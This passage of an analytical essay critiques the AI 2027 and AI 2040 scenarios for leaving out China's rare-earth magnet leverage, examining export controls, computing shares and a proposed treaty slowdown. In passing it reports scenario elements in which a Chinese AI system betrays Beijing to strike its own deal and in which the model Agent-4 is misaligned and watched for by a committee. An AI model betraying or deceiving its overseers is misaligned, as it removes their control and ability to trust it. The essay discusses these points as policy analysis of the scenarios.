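American plants could make only about 4,500 tonnes of magnets a year in 2025. At three kilograms each, the robots would need the equivalent of more than 60% of China's total magnet exports that year. Some of the machines would be drones or fixed factory equipment with smaller motors or none, but even the lower figure is well above American capacity. The scenario's economic boom therefore depends on magnets that China could stop supplying.

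Kokotajlo and Lifland have a reasonable answer in their notes. They expect millions of superintelligent systems to find new mines and invent better chemical processes, and such systems might also solve the shortage of separation expertise outside China. The systems could also design motors without rare earths, or take magnets out of existing cars and machines. Building the mines and refineries would still take time. In the scenario, factories convert about five times faster than American factories did in the Second World War. If mines were also built five times faster than usual, one that normally takes eight years would take 19 months. After a cut-off in December 2027, a new mine could not replace the lost supply until mid-2029.

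Beijing's threat to withhold magnets would be useful only while its officials still controlled the exports. Once AI systems run the economy, a bargain between human governments may have little effect. In both endings, the Chinese AI system eventually betrays Beijing, and it could hand over the magnets as part of its own deal.

### The case that the scenarios omit something important

In *AI 2027*, Washington tightens export controls twice and suffers no harm from doing so, while China falls further behind and plans for war. In reality, Washington gave up or postponed several controls in 2025 and 2026, partly under Chinese pressure. A realistic White House in August 2027 would at least consider the risk to the US supply of rare-earth magnets before tightening the controls again.

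The omission also makes war look closer than it may be. If its treaty proposal failed, Beijing could do many things before invading Taiwan, most of them less damaging to itself and easier to reverse. It could slow down licences, ban exports to a few American companies or restore the rules on foreign-made goods that it suspended in 2025. In the story, Beijing goes almost directly from diplomacy to military plans, so Washington seems to have to choose between winning and fighting.

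Chip concessions would change the race too. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate in their notes that China has computing power equal to 3 million H100 chips in mid-2026. Of the 1.5 million it has added over the previous year, Huawei makes about 800,000, smugglers bring in 450,000 and legal imports supply 250,000. If Beijing won the right to buy another million H200s, which have the same processing performance as the H100, its total would rise by a third. Its share of the world's computing power would rise from 12% to about 16% if those chips would otherwise have gone elsewhere. DeepCent would still be behind, but it would have more computing power for its own research.

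The publication dates are only a partial excuse. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published before the magnet shortage of May 2025, but Japan's experience in 2010 was well known, and Beijing had been restricting gallium and germanium since 2023. *Situational Awareness* came out after those restrictions began and still described the competition mainly in terms of chips, electricity and stolen algorithms.

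The criticism here is only that the scenarios give China almost no leverage to back its peaceful requests. They may overestimate China in other ways. The theft of OpenBrain's model gives DeepCent a system it could not have built by then, and Beijing merges rival companies with surprisingly little trouble.

### Would the threat still work at the end of the race?

The main reason to think that leaving out minerals does little harm is the speed of AI progress in the scenario. If superintelligence arrives two months after the crucial vote, Washington can run down its mineral stocks and accept a few closed factories. The mineral threat would matter far more if progress were a fifth as fast, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues also considered plausible.

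Another reply is that governments yield less as the stakes rise. Aschenbrenner's argument against treaties implies this, because a government that thinks it could fall behind permanently will accept almost any economic loss. The record partly supports him. Washington kept its ban on Blackwell sales to China and issued the remote access rule in November 2026, while the US was still short of some Chinese minerals. But higher stakes can also make officials more afraid of their own AI. The slowdown ending depends on that fear, and a committee worried about Agent-4 would ask for less in return for stopping it.

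Washington's past concessions are weak precedents for either outcome. They involved recent restrictions and older chips, so they don't show that Washington would stop the country's most important AI project. They also differ from a mutual slowdown, because a chip sale helps only China, while a slowdown that both sides observed would also limit DeepCent.

The last defence of these scenarios is that every scenario has to leave things out. *AI 2027* is presented as one of many possible futures, and its writers invited others to publish alternatives. They had run about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Adding a Chinese cut-off of rare-earth magnets would mean adding stockpiles, American retaliation and the reactions of Japan and Europe, which would make the scenario too long for most readers.

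That defence is weaker for a text that people use to think about policy. Kokotajlo himself recommends what Lawfare calls "scenario scrutiny", testing a proposal by writing out in detail how it might work in practice. Testing tighter US export controls this way would include working out how China might respond. A shorter alternative story, *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, shows that one supply shock can fit into a readable plot. In it, the loss of TSMC's factories puts a hard limit on computing power for about five years, although both countries rush to build replacements.

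The forecasting record of *AI 2027* doesn't settle the question either. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits the scenario with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. The blog's author helped write the scenario, so he is not a neutral judge, but the prediction was a good one. The scenario's estimate that China would be about six months behind in mid-2026 also looks close to later estimates. Both predictions are about technology, so they are little evidence of how a president would respond to a shortage of rare-earth magnets.

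### How the AI 2027 group changed its approach

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, gives agreement with China a much larger role than the group's earlier *AI 2027* did. In the new scenario, subtitled "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Unlike *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants the two countries to agree to a "verified slowdown" and companies to be open about almost everything except their models' parameters.

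Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the agreement as a ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The extra decade would be used to solve alignment and spread control of the technology more widely. Semafor calls the plan a temporary pause and reports that people who want faster AI development have already criticised it.

Plan A makes China a necessary partner, which *AI 2027* did only after its characters had missed their best chances. But a role in a treaty is different from leverage, and the Axios account explains why both countries should want the slowdown without describing what either could threaten if the other refused. Kokotajlo told Axios he thought a good policy was worth recommending even to an audience that would probably not listen.

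The scenario leaves out why an American president would sign the agreement. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He reports that the individual writers gave Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening. Chinese pressure could produce that political change, as could a serious accident or a shift in public opinion. Relying on Chinese pressure would be risky, because a president who signed under threat would have a reason to leave the agreement once the threat weakened.

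Timing makes that risk worse, because China's hold over magnet supplies should weaken well before 2040 and so could not enforce an agreement that has to last until then. Friedman reports that the group gives its deal a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, which is about 6% a year if the risk were constant. Once Beijing could no longer threaten to cut off magnets, the yearly risk could rise, unless Beijing had found other leverage or both countries had come to value the agreement for its own sake.

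AI Futures Project also revisited the American side of the race in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which gives OpenBrain two domestic rivals only one month behind. A deal with Beijing would remove just one reason to race. If OpenBrain alone stopped, it would lose its lead to an American company before DeepCent could catch up, so Washington would have to restrict all three American companies before it could promise China anything.

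In July 2025 AI Futures Project pushed its median forecast for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half, but in the title of an update published on 10 November 2026, it said the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All". If so, it would come while the United States still depends heavily on Chinese magnets. A very fast explosion would leave Beijing little time to use that advantage, while a slow one could give American and allied plants time to replace the supply. The threat to withhold magnets would be most useful if AI took between several months and a few years to go from automating research to superintelligence.

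### Which assumptions would have to change?

A revised *AI 2027* would need to account for Chinese retaliation against tighter chip controls. Before the August 2027 restrictions, some US officials would warn that China could cut off magnet supplies, and others would argue that Beijing was bluffing. China would also need more options between a polite request and an invasion, and the robot boom of 2028 would need a plausible source of magnets. China's share of computing power would depend partly on the concessions the two governments had exchanged, so it could end up higher than in the original.

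Much of the story could stay as it is. DeepCent would still be months behind and short of chips, and Beijing would still have strong reasons to steal a better model. A magnet shortage would not affect whether Agent-4 is misaligned or whether OpenBrain's researchers notice. A sufficiently fast intelligence explosion would also be over before the shortage did much damage.

Giving China more bargaining power would not necessarily make *AI 2027* end better. If Beijing used it to get a slowdown, OpenBrain would have more time to discover what was wrong with Agent-4. If it asked for chips instead, DeepCent would narrow OpenBrain's lead, and the committee would have even less time for safety. In the scenario, China's leader asks for a pause when he is losing and has become afraid of AI, but a leader who thought better chips would let him win might ask for those first.
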